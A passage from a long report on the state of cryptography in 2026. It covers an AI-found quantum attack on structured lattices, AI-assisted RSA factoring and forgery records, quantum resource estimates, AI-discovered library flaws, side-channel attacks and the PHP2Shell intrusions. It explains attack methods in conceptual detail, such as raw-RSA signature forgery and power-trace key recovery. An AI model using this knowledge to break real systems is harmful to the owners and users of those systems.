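| 1,024 | 2^1000 | 2^307 |
| 4,096 | 2^1728 | 2^1229 |
| 8,192 | 2^2197 | 2^2458 |
| 65,536 | 2^4096 | 2^19661 |

In this example, the quasi-polynomial method needs fewer operations than the other method only once n exceeds about 6,900. At that size both need more than 2^2000 operations, so neither is practical. Anyone choosing a key size of 1,024 could therefore ignore the quasi-polynomial method.

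But a refinement to the first formula could greatly change this comparison. Halving its exponent would reduce the work required at n = 1,024 to 2^500, still more than the exponential method's 2^307. Replacing the cube with a square would reduce it to 2^100. An asymptotic result is therefore little evidence about the security of today's keys, but researchers can use it to decide where to look for a better attack.

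The design of the standards provides some further protection. IT-Administrator explains that the new algorithm's advantage appears only as the number of terms in each polynomial grows. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep that number at 256 in every version and gain strength by using more polynomials. If designers had raised the number of terms, security against quantum computers would have grown much more slowly than they believed.

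### The review group's assessment

CIRG consists of 21 cryptographers, named in IT之家's *松口气* (2026). Anthropic showed them its findings on November 16, and they published a first assessment on November 30. Some of them, such as Vadim Lyubashevsky, Vinod Vaikuntanathan, Chris Peikert and Daniele Micciancio, helped develop lattice cryptography and might be expected to defend it. The group also includes people known for breaking cryptographic schemes, such as Nadia Heninger and Phong Nguyen.

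Their assessment is the source of Lyubashevsky's statement that 2^1000 quantum operations would not be enough to attack ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, the weakest versions of the two standards. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second since the Big Bang would have completed only about 2^118. The attack also requires far more computation than the best known attacks, which are themselves infeasible. The group calls the amount of computation "galactic", after mathematicians' joke name for algorithms that are superb in theory but unusable in practice.

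Some news reports got this figure wrong. NPR wrote that the attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 qubits, which would take more atoms than the observable universe contains. The group was counting operations, and a quantum computer can perform many operations on the same qubits, which are its units of memory. Thoughtworks says the attack would take billions of reliable qubits. That many could physically exist, though engineers are nowhere near building them, and the number of operations is a far greater obstacle.

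According to NPR, researchers who had seen the paper said that a fairly simple change to lattice-based methods could protect against the attack if it ever became practical.

The group nevertheless expects somebody to improve the attack soon. The important question is whether improvements will ever make the real standards easier to break. Anthropic tried and failed to extend the method into a practical threat, and it still ranks ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available. But it also says the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices, and it calls the work "a limited signal" that they may have further weaknesses. This seems fair, because the attack poses no danger to present keys but shows that a quantum algorithm can use a symmetry that the best earlier attacks could not.

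NIST said on December 3 that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. CIRG advises organizations to keep replacing RSA and elliptic curves with post-quantum schemes. Breaking the older systems would take a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack requires, so delaying because of the attack would leave an organization with the weaker protection. CIRG also recommends the highest security level that each application can support. For ML-KEM, moving from the middle level to the top one raises the traffic needed to agree on a key from 2,272 to 3,136 bytes, which most applications can probably handle.

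### Hybrids and other mathematics

A hybrid uses two schemes together. For example, a browser and a server agree on one secret with ML-KEM and another with an elliptic curve, then hash the two together to make the session key. An attacker who breaks only one scheme cannot compute the key. The elliptic curve adds 64 bytes to ML-KEM-768's 2,272, less than 3 percent, so the extra protection is worth having. Schneier drew the same lesson from Chen's failed attack in 2024, asking readers to imagine that nobody had yet found the mistake.

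However, this common pairing would not help against an attack like Anthropic's. The elliptic curve protects the data if somebody breaks ML-KEM with an ordinary computer, but as Thoughtworks points out, any quantum computer able to run the new attack could also easily break elliptic curves. A hybrid guards against quantum attacks on lattices only if both halves resist quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. Mullvad's combination of ML-KEM with McEliece meets that condition, though the summer's attacks on McEliece have reduced confidence in it.

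SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, is already a good alternative for digital signatures. It relies only on hash functions, and Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* confirms that the lattice attack does not affect it. Its main drawback is the size of its signatures, which take at least 7,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 for ML-DSA-44 and about 64 for an elliptic curve. Justin Drake, a researcher at Ethereum, argues in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) that Anthropic's release vindicates Bitcoin's and Ethereum's plans to use only hash-based signatures. The case for doing so is strong for systems that mostly need signatures and must keep them secure for decades.

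Encryption has fewer alternatives, because no known method lets strangers securely agree on a key using hash functions alone. In 2025 NIST chose HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. HQC's codes also have a repeating structure, which keeps its keys small, so switching from lattices to codes does not remove every worry about symmetry. FrodoKEM avoids such structure, but its keys are about twelve times as large as ML-KEM's. CIRG strongly recommends that NIST and other bodies standardize more public-key schemes with diverse designs, even if they are somewhat less efficient.

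There are even fewer alternatives for homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Nearly all practical schemes use structured lattices, often with polynomials of 32,768 terms or more. The advantage of Anthropic's algorithm grows with the number of terms, so Anthropic's warning about scaling probably matters more for these schemes than for ML-KEM. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin responded to the papers by calling for other mathematical foundations for this kind of cryptography, "at least as a backup".

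## AI and the cost of breaking RSA and elliptic curves

Most websites still prove their identity with RSA or elliptic-curve signatures. AI could help break these older systems sooner by speeding up known attacks, finding new algorithms for ordinary computers, or accelerating work on quantum computers. There was some progress on all three in 2026. That progress has noticeably weakened 1,024-bit RSA keys, which NIST no longer allows for new signatures, but the 2,048-bit keys in common use are still far from being broken.

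### How the number field sieve works

To break an RSA key by factoring, an attacker has to split a public number N into its two secret primes. The best methods look for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by N. If N = 1,649, then 41² (1,681) leaves a remainder of 32 and 43² (1,849) leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, which is 80². So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder. Since 41 × 43 leaves 114, the difference 114² − 80², or 34 × 194, must be a multiple of 1,649. The greatest common factor of 1,649 and 34 is 17, and that of 1,649 and 194 is 97, so N = 17 × 97.

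This worked because 32 and 200 have no prime factors except 2 and 5, which makes it easy to see that their product is a square. When N is hundreds of digits long, such convenient remainders are rare. The number field sieve uses more advanced algebra to produce smaller numbers, which are more likely to split into small primes. Bai, Brent and Thomé, in *Root optimization of polynomials in the number field sieve*, list its stages:

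1. Polynomial selection. The software chooses two polynomials that are linked through N. Together they turn any pair of whole numbers into two new numbers.
2. Sieving. Computers try vast quantities of pairs and keep those for which both new numbers split into small primes. Each success is called a relation.
3. Filtering. The software discards duplicates and relations that it cannot use.
4. Linear algebra. It looks for a set of relations in which every prime appears an even number of times, so that their product is a square. This means solving an enormous system of equations.
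5. Square roots. As in the example, the roots of the two squares usually reveal the factors after a few tries.

The older quadratic sieve is closer to the example with 1,649. According to figures cited in *CUDA-MPQS* (2026), going from 140 to 150 digits multiplied its work by about 6.5. The number field sieve's work grows much more slowly as numbers get longer. Emmanuel Thomé of the French institute Inria told Scientific American, for *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, that going from 250 to 260 digits should roughly triple the work. In November 2026, *Private key sieves for improved attacks on RSA* (2026) still described the number field sieve as the fastest known practical method for large numbers.

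### Two records in September 2026

Thomé was part of the team that factored RSA-250, an 829-bit challenge number, in 2020. According to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), the computation took 2,700 core-years, equivalent to one processor core running for 2,700 years, and was spread over tens of thousands of machines.

Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, a 260-digit (862-bit) number, on September 3, 2026. Root.cz reports that Lu adapted CADO-NFS, the free software behind the 2020 record, to run the most demanding stages on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. The job took about two weeks and used about 4,900 GPU-days, 3,813 of them for sieving. It collected 8.3 billion distinct relations and reduced them to a system with 656 million rows. Lu put the equivalent cost at about $414,000.

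Cognition's Devin coding agents helped write and tune the GPU code, adjust settings and organize the runs, but they didn't contribute a new algorithm. Lu estimates that the project cut the cost of sieving about tenfold compared with the best public work. That estimate includes the benefit of using GPUs, so AI accounts for only part of the reduction.

Later that month Steve Weis of Anthropic, who also co-wrote the paper on HAWK, factored the 896-bit number RSA-896. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing software for GPUs and that the factoring took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) notes that Weis's work does not affect RSA-2048, despite the rumors that spread in November.

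### From 862 bits to 2,048

How much harder is a real key? In the lecture slides *CSE291-14* (Thomé, 2022), the cost of the number field sieve is L_N(1/3, (64/9)^(1/3) + o(1)). Without the o(1) term, this means

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

The table applies this formula to four key sizes and scales up Lu's $414,000 in proportion.

| Key size | Result of the formula | Work compared with RSA-260 | Cost at Lu's prices |
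|---|---|---|---|
| 862 bits | 2^80.5 | 1 | $414,000 |
| 896 bits | 2^81.9 | 2.6 | $1.1 million |
| 1,024 bits | 2^86.8 | 78 | $32 million |
| 2,048 bits | 2^116.9 | 9 × 10^10 | $4 × 10^16 |

A 2,048-bit RSA key is roughly 10^11 times harder to factor than RSA-260, and factoring one would cost something like 300 years of the world's economic output. Eight more tenfold savings like Lu's would bring the cost below $1 billion, but better code can save only a limited amount once the chips are busy nearly all the time. Factoring a 1,024-bit key would cost $32 million, which many governments could afford.

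These are rough estimates. The o(1) term shrinks toward zero as N grows, but nobody knows its exact value at practical sizes. If it changed the 1.923 to 1.8 or 2.0 throughout, the ratio for 2,048 bits would be about 2 × 10^10 or 2.5 × 10^11. The formula also ignores constant factors and memory requirements. The system of equations grows roughly as the square root of the total work, so for a 2,048-bit key it would have about 300,000 times as many rows as Lu's. The machines solving it would have to exchange data constantly, which probably makes the real job harder than the formula indicates.

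Two comparisons still give reason to trust the general scale. Weis's run used about 2.2 times as many GPU-years as Lu's, close to the predicted 2.6, though the chips may have differed. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, used different equations to estimate that an 862-bit key has 74 bits of security. NIST rates a 2,048-bit key at 112 bits, 38 bits higher, which means that breaking it would take about 3 × 10^11 times as much work.

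### Forging signatures without factoring

So engineering alone won't break a 2,048-bit key. A better algorithm could reduce the computation needed far more, and one already exists for a special use of RSA.

In "raw" RSA, which signs a number exactly as it arrives, multiplying the signatures on 2 and 3 gives the signature on 6. An attacker who gets a device to sign many well-chosen numbers can therefore combine the results into signatures that the device never made. *When e-th Roots Become Easier Than Factoring* (Joux, Naccache and Thomé, 2007) shows how to do this with the number field sieve. After collecting signatures from the device and doing a long calculation, the attacker can forge a signature on any message without learning the private key.

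A team from UC San Diego and Inria first demonstrated the idea at full size in September 2026, when it forged 1,024-bit signatures. The team had a commercial hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys, answer about four billion (2^32) requests. According to *Des chercheurs publient une nouvelle méthode pour casser les signatures RSA*, the main calculation took 1,380 core-years over five months, and each further forgery takes about 180 core-years. Factoring the same key would take between 500,000 and a million core-years.

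Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives the estimated number of operations for longer keys:

| RSA key | Factoring | Forgery with access to raw RSA |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 2^80 | 2^65 |
| 2,048 bits | 2^112 | 2^90 |
| 3,072 bits | 2^128 | 2^105 |
| 4,096 bits | 2^144 | 2^119 |

At 2,048 bits, the attack reduces the work by a factor of about four million, far more than any recent improvement in code. It still takes 2^25 times as much work as the 1,024-bit attack, or tens of billions of core-years at the September rate.

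Most uses of RSA are not exposed, because the signing software adds padding (extra bytes in a fixed or random pattern) instead of signing whatever number it receives. One exception is Privacy Pass, a protocol that lets people prove they passed a check without revealing who they are, because its server signs numbers it cannot see. An attacker would have to request about 2^43 tokens, roughly nine trillion. In Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026), the cryptographer Nadia Heninger, a member of the team, compares that number with the traffic Cloudflare handles in a day. Most versions of Privacy Pass also change their keys regularly, which leaves an attacker less time to collect the signatures.

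The team wrote all its code by hand and used no GPUs. Heninger said that AI and GPUs would "almost certainly" reduce the cost further.

### What DeepMind's agents added

They did so within about six weeks. In November, Google DeepMind published two papers on RSA, the first written with cryptographers from UC San Diego and Inria. Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that two AI agents repeated the September forgery on the same key, using 391 core-years instead of 1,380. The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 distributed experiments and fixed their own bugs. The calculation took 3.2 days on up to 300,000 cores, plus 16 GPUs.

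Most of this 3.5-fold saving came from better code and organization. The test was also somewhat easier than the original, because a program replaced the signing device and the agents knew the target in advance. But the agents turned an existing method into a working large-scale attack in less than four days. This is perhaps more worrying than the saving, because few people have the skills to run the number field sieve at this size.

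The same paper's mathematical advance concerns padding. In PKCS#1 v1.5, a common signature format, a 1,024-bit block is mostly fixed bytes, and a hash of the message fills the rest. Some hardware modules let the calling program supply part of the block. If an attacker controls at least 65 of the block's 128 bytes, the padding no longer makes forgery any harder. The attack doesn't apply if the device computes the hash itself, because the attacker then lacks that control.

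The 1,600-fold gain applies to a harder case, in which the attacker controls only a 32-byte hash such as SHA-256. It compares the estimated computation needed by the new method with that needed by the previous algorithm for the same task. DeepMind has not run the method at a realistic size, so the figure does not show a 1,600-fold cut in the 1,380 core-years. The Russian technology site iXBT reports that the gain applies when the attacker controls about half the block, but Antipov's account is more detailed and distinguishes the two cases.

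DeepMind's other paper is about factoring many keys at once. Keys of the same length can share one of the two polynomials in the number field sieve, so an attacker can do that polynomial's half of the sieving once and reuse the results for every key. Don Coppersmith proposed this "factorization factory" in the 1990s, and *Batch NFS* (Bernstein and Lange, 2014) calculated how much a large batch reduces the work per key. DeepMind's version would cut the work for each additional 1,024-bit key by a factor of about 30, after preparation that takes about as much work as breaking one key. On those figures, an attacker could factor 100 keys with a little more work than it takes to factor four separately. The estimate comes from a mathematical model, and nobody has implemented the algorithm.

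Both results make it riskier to keep relying on 1,024-bit keys. NIST's rules still let systems verify old signatures made with these keys, so a forger might find a system that accepts a forged one. Keys of 2,048 bits and longer remain secure, as Kovacs (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*.

### Google's paper on factoring time

On November 25, Google published a paper in which its agent system Cogentic, which runs on Gemini 4, presents a proof of a new upper limit on the time needed to factor any whole number. The result is harmless in practice, though it sounds more dangerous. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that people supplied only the opening instruction and that the system also formalized the proof in Lean. But Google had not yet released the Lean files, and outside experts still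 had to examine the argument.

The usual running-time formula for the number field sieve rests on unproven assumptions about how often numbers split into small primes. The best upper bound on factoring time without such assumptions had been L_N(1/2, 1), which Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance proved in 1992. Cogentic's paper gives a bound of L_N(1/3, 105). The smaller fraction makes this bound grow more slowly for very large N, but the constant 105 is far larger than the sieve's 1.923.

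For a 2,048-bit key, leaving out the o(1) terms, the 1992 guarantee is about 2^146 steps and the new one is about 2^6,400. Dividing by every possible factor would take fewer than 2^1,024 steps. The new guarantee is better than the 1992 one only once numbers reach about 60 trillion bits, so it doesn't make any RSA key easier to break. If the proof holds up, though, an AI system will have improved a limit that experts had left unchanged for 34 years.

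### Could AI find a fast classical algorithm?

According to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este pe punctul de a face securitatea online inutilă*, after an Anthropic system proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the mathematician and Fields medalist Peter Scholze told The Times that all public-key cryptography was in danger. He estimated that breaking it, as a purely mathematical problem, is no harder than proving the Riemann hypothesis.

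That deserves to be taken seriously, but a fast factoring algorithm may not exist, whereas mathematicians had strong reasons to believe that the Riemann hypothesis was true and therefore that a proof probably existed.

Elliptic curves look better protected than RSA against ordinary computers. The private key is a number k, and the public key is the sum of k copies of a fixed point on the curve. The number field sieve depends on splitting numbers into small primes, and nobody has found a useful equivalent for points on the curves in common use. The best known attack on a 256-bit curve needs about 2^128 steps. Faster code would make little difference at that scale, so breaking the curve on an ordinary computer would probably require a new idea.

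### Shor's algorithm

For a quantum computer, the new idea is more than 30 years old. Shor's algorithm turns factoring into the search for a repeating pattern. Take 1,649 again, and divide successive powers of 2 by it. The remainders start 2, 4, 8, 16 and eventually repeat every 48 steps. Halfway through the cycle, 2^24 leaves 290. The neighbors of 290 are 289 and 291, and they share the factors 17 and 97 with 1,649. (If the halfway point gives nothing useful, one starts again with powers of another number.)

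An ordinary computer can easily find a cycle of 48 steps, but the cycle for a 2,048-bit number is normally far too long. A quantum computer can put a register into a combination of a huge number of exponents and calculate all the corresponding remainders in one operation. Reading the register at that point would give only one random result, so the algorithm first applies a quantum Fourier transform, which makes the possibilities that don't fit the cycle largely cancel out. The reading then gives partial information about the cycle's length, and an ordinary computer does the remaining calculations. For elliptic curves, a similar method finds a pattern that reveals k.

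### How many qubits an attack needs

Real qubits make frequent errors, so a quantum computer has to combine many physical qubits into each reliable one. This is where most of the cost lies, and the estimates for RSA-2048 have fallen quickly:

- In 2019, Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated 20 million physical qubits and eight hours.
- In May 2025, Gidney, in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025), reduced this to under a million qubits and under a week.
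- A group in Sydney has since proposed a design with fewer than 100,000 qubits.

The two Google estimates assume the same hardware, a flat grid on which each qubit interacts only with its neighbors. According to Saylor Academy's *Breaking RSA Using Shor's Algorithm*, they also assume that about one operation in 1,000 goes wrong and that each round of error checking takes a millionth of a second. Gidney's later design needs fewer qubits mostly because it runs longer. The earlier design's 20 million qubits for eight hours come to 160 million qubit-hours, and the later design's million qubits for a week come to 168 million.

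The Sydney design saves qubits by using a different type of error-correcting code, called LDPC. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds the claim plausible but warns that these codes need measurements that link distant qubits. Such measurements are hard to engineer, especially with the superconducting circuits that Google's estimates assume.

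A design that needs few qubits can also take a very long time to run. Critics of a 2026 design based on neutral atoms pointed out that its most compact version would need 117 years to break one RSA-2048 key. Its designers replied that this version was one extreme of a range and that versions with more qubits would be faster.

Quantum computers will probably break elliptic-curve cryptography slightly before they break RSA. As Aaronson explains, the amount of computation Shor's algorithm needs depends mainly on the length of the key. Elliptic-curve keys are usually 256 bits long, compared with 2,048 for RSA. Bitcoin's signatures, for example, use a 256-bit curve.

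AI has had a smaller part in this than in the factoring records. Exame mentions that Google's agents found ways to lower the estimated resources for quantum calculations. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026) describes a framework in which AI agents write quantum algorithms with machine-checkable proofs. It includes complete attacks on RSA-2048 and on P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. The RSA program takes only the public number and, for keys that meet a mild condition on their primes, returns a factor with at least 99 percent probability. The proofs also cover how many quantum gates and how much time and space the programs need.

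Work like this could make estimates more reliable and perhaps lower them further, since AI agents can improve software and error-correcting codes without a laboratory. Building the machine is slower because it requires manufacturing tens or hundreds of thousands of good qubits, connecting them and keeping them stable for days, and each design needs physical testing. Aaronson was unsure how much the Sydney estimate shortened the wait for a working attack, but suggested perhaps a few months.

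## Software flaws, stolen keys and past cryptographic failures

Deployed cryptography has usually failed because of ordinary problems such as software flaws, rather than better factoring or a quantum computer. In *Why Does Cryptographic Software Fail?* (2014), David Lazar and colleagues examined 269 cryptographic flaws listed in a public catalog between January 2011 and May 2014. In 83 percent of cases, an application had misused a cryptographic library, for example by not checking certificates properly. The other 17 percent were errors in the libraries themselves. These errors can do more damage because thousands of programs may share one library.

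Many flaws in cryptographic libraries have little to do with cryptography. In *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), Jenny Blessing, Michael Specter and Daniel Weitzner classed only 27 percent of the library flaws they studied as cryptographic. Another 37 percent were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't.

### Flaws that AI found in cryptographic libraries

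Experts had audited OpenSSL, the library that secures most internet traffic, for many years before AI systems began to search it. *AISLE Discovers Three of the Four OpenSSL Vulnerabilities of 2025* (Fort, 2025) reported that an AI system had found three of the four security flaws the project had published that year by October. Fort's security company, AISLE, built the system.

OpenSSL announced twelve more vulnerabilities on January 27, 2026. AISLE had found all of them, including some that had been in the code for decades. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's claim that it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws assigned CVE numbers in 2025. OpenSSL's official list, *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, credits AISLE's Fort with finding the most serious of the twelve, so the evidence doesn't come only from the company.

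The table shows four of the flaws.

| Location in OpenSSL | What an attacker could do | Severity | Fix released |
|---|---|---|---|
| SM2, a Chinese signature standard, on some ARM chips | Possibly recover a private key by timing the computer | Moderate | September 30, 2025 |
| Code that reads encrypted messages | Crash the program and possibly run commands | High | January 27, 2026 |
| Code that reads password-protected key files | The same, if somebody opens a malicious file | Moderate | January 27, 2026 |
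| Low-level functions for OCB, an encryption mode | Read the last few bytes of some messages | Low | January 27, 2026 |

OpenSSL rated the other nine January flaws Low. AISLE reported the SM2 flaw in August 2025 and the January ones that autumn and winter, so the fixes took a few weeks to a few months.

The High-rated flaw shows that such an attack needs little cryptanalysis. An encrypted message carries a nonce, whose length the sender chooses. OpenSSL copied the nonce into a fixed-size buffer without checking that it fit, so an overlong nonce overwrote neighboring memory. This happened before the program checked whether the message was authentic, so the attacker didn't need a key.

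Claude Mythos Preview found flaws that were more directly cryptographic. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes mistakes in several popular libraries' code for TLS, the remote-login protocol SSH and AES-GCM, a way of using AES that also detects tampering. Some let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt traffic. A critical one, which let an attacker bypass certificate checks, became public on April 7, the day of the report. Two others were still unpatched, so Anthropic published only hashes of its write-ups. The hashes reveal nothing now but will let Anthropic prove later that the write-ups already existed.

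One affected library was wolfSSL, which runs in billions of devices. According to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, an attacker could have used the flaw to forge certificates, which might have made a fake bank website look genuine. The developers have patched it, and they give their average time from report to source code fix as 36 hours. But many copies of the library are built into appliances and industrial equipment, where each manufacturer has to issue new firmware and each owner has to install it.

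A certificate check that accepts a bad certificate has a logic bug. The program does not crash, so older tools that feed in random data and wait for a crash tend to miss it. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could compare what code does with what its designers meant it to do, which makes logic bugs much easier to find. They are also harder to confirm, because there is no crash to show that something went wrong.

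Reviewers examined 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical in more than 1,000 open-source projects of all kinds. They judged 90.6 percent valid and agreed that 62.4 percent were high or critical, eWeek reports. But as of April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws found by then, partly because people had to check each report before sending it. The need for people to check results also slows AI cryptanalysis, but here attackers can act without waiting for those checks.

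### Side channels

A program can work correctly and still leak its key. To sign with RSA, a computer raises a number to a secret power. The simplest method goes through the power's binary digits, squaring a running result at each digit and also multiplying it by the original number when the digit is 1. If the secret power is 13, or 1101 in binary, the extra multiplication occurs at the first, second and fourth digits. Somebody measuring the chip's electricity use can see which steps include the extra multiplication and read off the key.

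Power use is one example of a side channel, a physical trace of a secret calculation. Paul Kocher described timing attacks in 1996, and he, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun published attacks based on power use in 1999. In 2003, David Brumley and Dan Boneh recovered an RSA key from an OpenSSL web server by timing its replies across a local network. The main defense against timing attacks is code that takes the same time whatever the key is.

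Post-quantum code has the same problem. *KyberSlash*, by Daniel Bernstein and colleagues, found that the reference code for Kyber, ML-KEM's predecessor, divided numbers that depended on the secret key. On some processors, division takes longer for some numbers than for others, so its timing can leak information about the key. The researchers used one such leak to recover keys within minutes and another to recover them in a few hours. The lattice mathematics was unaffected, and library maintainers quickly replaced the division.

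AI can find side channels by reading code, as AISLE's system did with SM2. It can also interpret side-channel measurements, which are noisy in practice. The attacker usually obtains a copy of the target device, runs it many times with known secrets, and trains a neural network to infer the secrets from the measurements. The attacker can then use the network on measurements from the real target.

Chip designers try to prevent this by adding random delays. In 2017 Eleonora Cagli, Cécile Dumas and Emmanuel Prouff showed that neural networks of a type developed for image recognition could work despite the delays. A stronger defense, masking, splits each secret value into several random pieces, so an attacker has to recover and combine all of them. Elena Dubrova and colleagues at Sweden's KTH attacked a version of Kyber that split its secrets into six pieces. *Breaking a Fifth-Order Masked Implementation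 of CRYSTALS-Kyber by Copy-Paste* (2022) reports that their network recovered individual bits of the message, the value from which both computers derive their shared key, with more than 99 percent accuracy.

If each bit were read with exactly 99 percent accuracy, an attacker would get all 256 bits right only about 8 percent of the time from a single reading, so repeated measurements would help greatly. The attacker also needs a probe near the chip and a similar device to practice on. This is good evidence of a danger to smart cards, payment terminals and stolen hardware, but we can infer little from it about the danger to a server in a guarded building.

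### Going around the cryptography

Adi Shamir, one of RSA's inventors, said in his 2002 Turing Award lecture that cryptography is "typically bypassed, not penetrated". Ross Anderson had reached a similar conclusion about banks in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), which found that thieves robbed British cash-machine customers mainly through dishonest staff and sloppy procedures. Attackers normally take the easiest route, and copying a key from a badly guarded server takes far less work than factoring a 2,048-bit number.

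Several incidents in autumn 2026 fit this view. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* describes a poisoned release of LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to AI models. The release collected login keys and cloud passwords from the computers of developers who installed it. At the hosting company Zeabur, an intruder used an old administrator password, stored unencrypted, to read more than 3.2 million records of customers' settings. Staff replaced one stolen key during the attack, but the next scheduled backup, which the intruder could read, contained the new key. In Denmark, someone used a small company's legitimate access to take data on 8.8 million people from the population register. A hacker told a newspaper that a former employee's leaked password had been enough to do this, but the claim is unconfirmed.

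Shamir's observation that attackers usually bypass cryptography is well supported while breaking it is harder, but it is less reliable as a forecast. If AI found an easy way to break elliptic-curve cryptography, attackers would have less reason to bypass it. The record also leaves out any ciphers that intelligence services have broken secretly. A bypass normally requires a separate intrusion for each victim, whereas someone with a mathematical break could decrypt recorded traffic without touching the victim's computer.

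### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs about 70 percent of websites whose language is known, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. On October 21, 2026, PHP's developers released fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell. Either flaw could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in.

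Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* traces the first flaw to an old decision about error handling. When PHP runs out of memory, it immediately abandons what it was doing and leaves behind half-built data, which the cleanup code treats as complete. An attacker who makes a request fail at the right moment, with the right contents, can use this data to take control. In the second flaw, according to the PHP team's *News Archive* (2026), information from one request remains after PHP has freed the memory holding it, so a later request may use it.

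The attack did not require breaking a cipher, because TLS encrypts a password on its way to a website but the server has to decrypt it to check it. The security company Wiz showed that one variant of the attack could copy such data from the server's memory and return it inside a cookie. The stolen data could include other users' passwords, access tokens and certificates, and the theft would leave no malicious program to find. OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw, made public in 2014, also leaked memory and could expose a server's private key.

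AI's main contribution was to show that a known bug was dangerous. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* reports that a PHP developer noticed signs of the first flaw in 2024. Nobody had demonstrated an attack, and the maintainers could not agree on a fix. The security company Calif began an audit on July 30, 2026, and reported a working attack on August 11. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day. Tom's Hardware credits the discovery to the model GPT-5.6 Sol, but a consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* says that a person chose where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004.

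The maintainers then had ten weeks to prepare a fix in private, but information leaked at the end. The flaws' catalog numbers appeared on a forum on October 20, and Calif posted a video of its attack by mistake. Another company published patched software more than six hours early, which let anyone compare the old and new code. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* records the first scan by a tool named after the flaws about ten hours before the official release. The senders of roughly a third of the early traffic from such tools labeled it as defensive.

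Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations that couldn't patch to take their systems offline. London's Metropolitan Police, some Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution, as did the Australian cyber agency's website, which carried its advice on the flaws.

In the most serious known intrusion, on October 23 and 24, a suspected Chinese state group combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to take over Palo Alto Networks firewalls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell*. The group had tailored its attack to nine versions of the firewall software, and the full attack took less than 15 minutes. Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network* reports that the group identified 19,000 firewalls, selected 240 and broke into 24, though other accounts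 put the last figure at 25.

The intruders decrypted a stored password inside a network linked to the US government and used it to list the organization's user accounts. They also tried to steal signing keys, which could have let them keep producing valid credentials after the organization patched the firewall. Investigators could not tell whether the theft succeeded. In Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (2026), the researcher Kevin Beaumont says a ransomware group was attacking the same make of firewall.

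The attackers' files contained traces of Claude Code and of tools set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. It is unclear how much AI helped them, but a test by the security firm Hacktron gives some idea of what it could do. In *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, a researcher gave five models a working attack and asked them to adapt it to a different website. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. None of the three open models succeeded. Each model was tested only once, so the evidence is thin, but it supports the warning in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that AI is shortening the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it.

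Known damage was still far smaller than many had feared. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. An attacker has to know how the target's copy of PHP arranges its memory, and a wrong guess usually crashes the process. Even against firewalls whose software was known, only about one attempt in ten worked.

The count of confirmed break-ins is probably too low, because stealing data from memory leaves little evidence and thieves often use stolen passwords months later. On November 19, Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) put the number of exposed servers at over 50 million, more than half of them still unpatched.

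### Six past failures

Older cases give a better idea of what happens when the cryptography itself fails or someone takes control of the keys. The table lists six, including one from October 2026.

| Case | What failed | Time until defenders or the public knew | Reach | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigma | A cipher machine and its operators' habits | From 1932 until after the war | Much of Germany's military radio traffic | Allied knowledge of submarine positions and military plans |
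| Flame | The MD5 hash function in Microsoft certificates | At least two years | About 1,000 computers, mostly in the Middle East | Espionage |
| DigiNotar | Security at a certification authority | About ten weeks | About 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran | Exposure of Google accounts; the company's bankruptcy |
| ROCA | Key generation in Infineon chips | About five years | Some 750,000 Estonian identity cards and many other devices | Replacement of keys; no known misuse |
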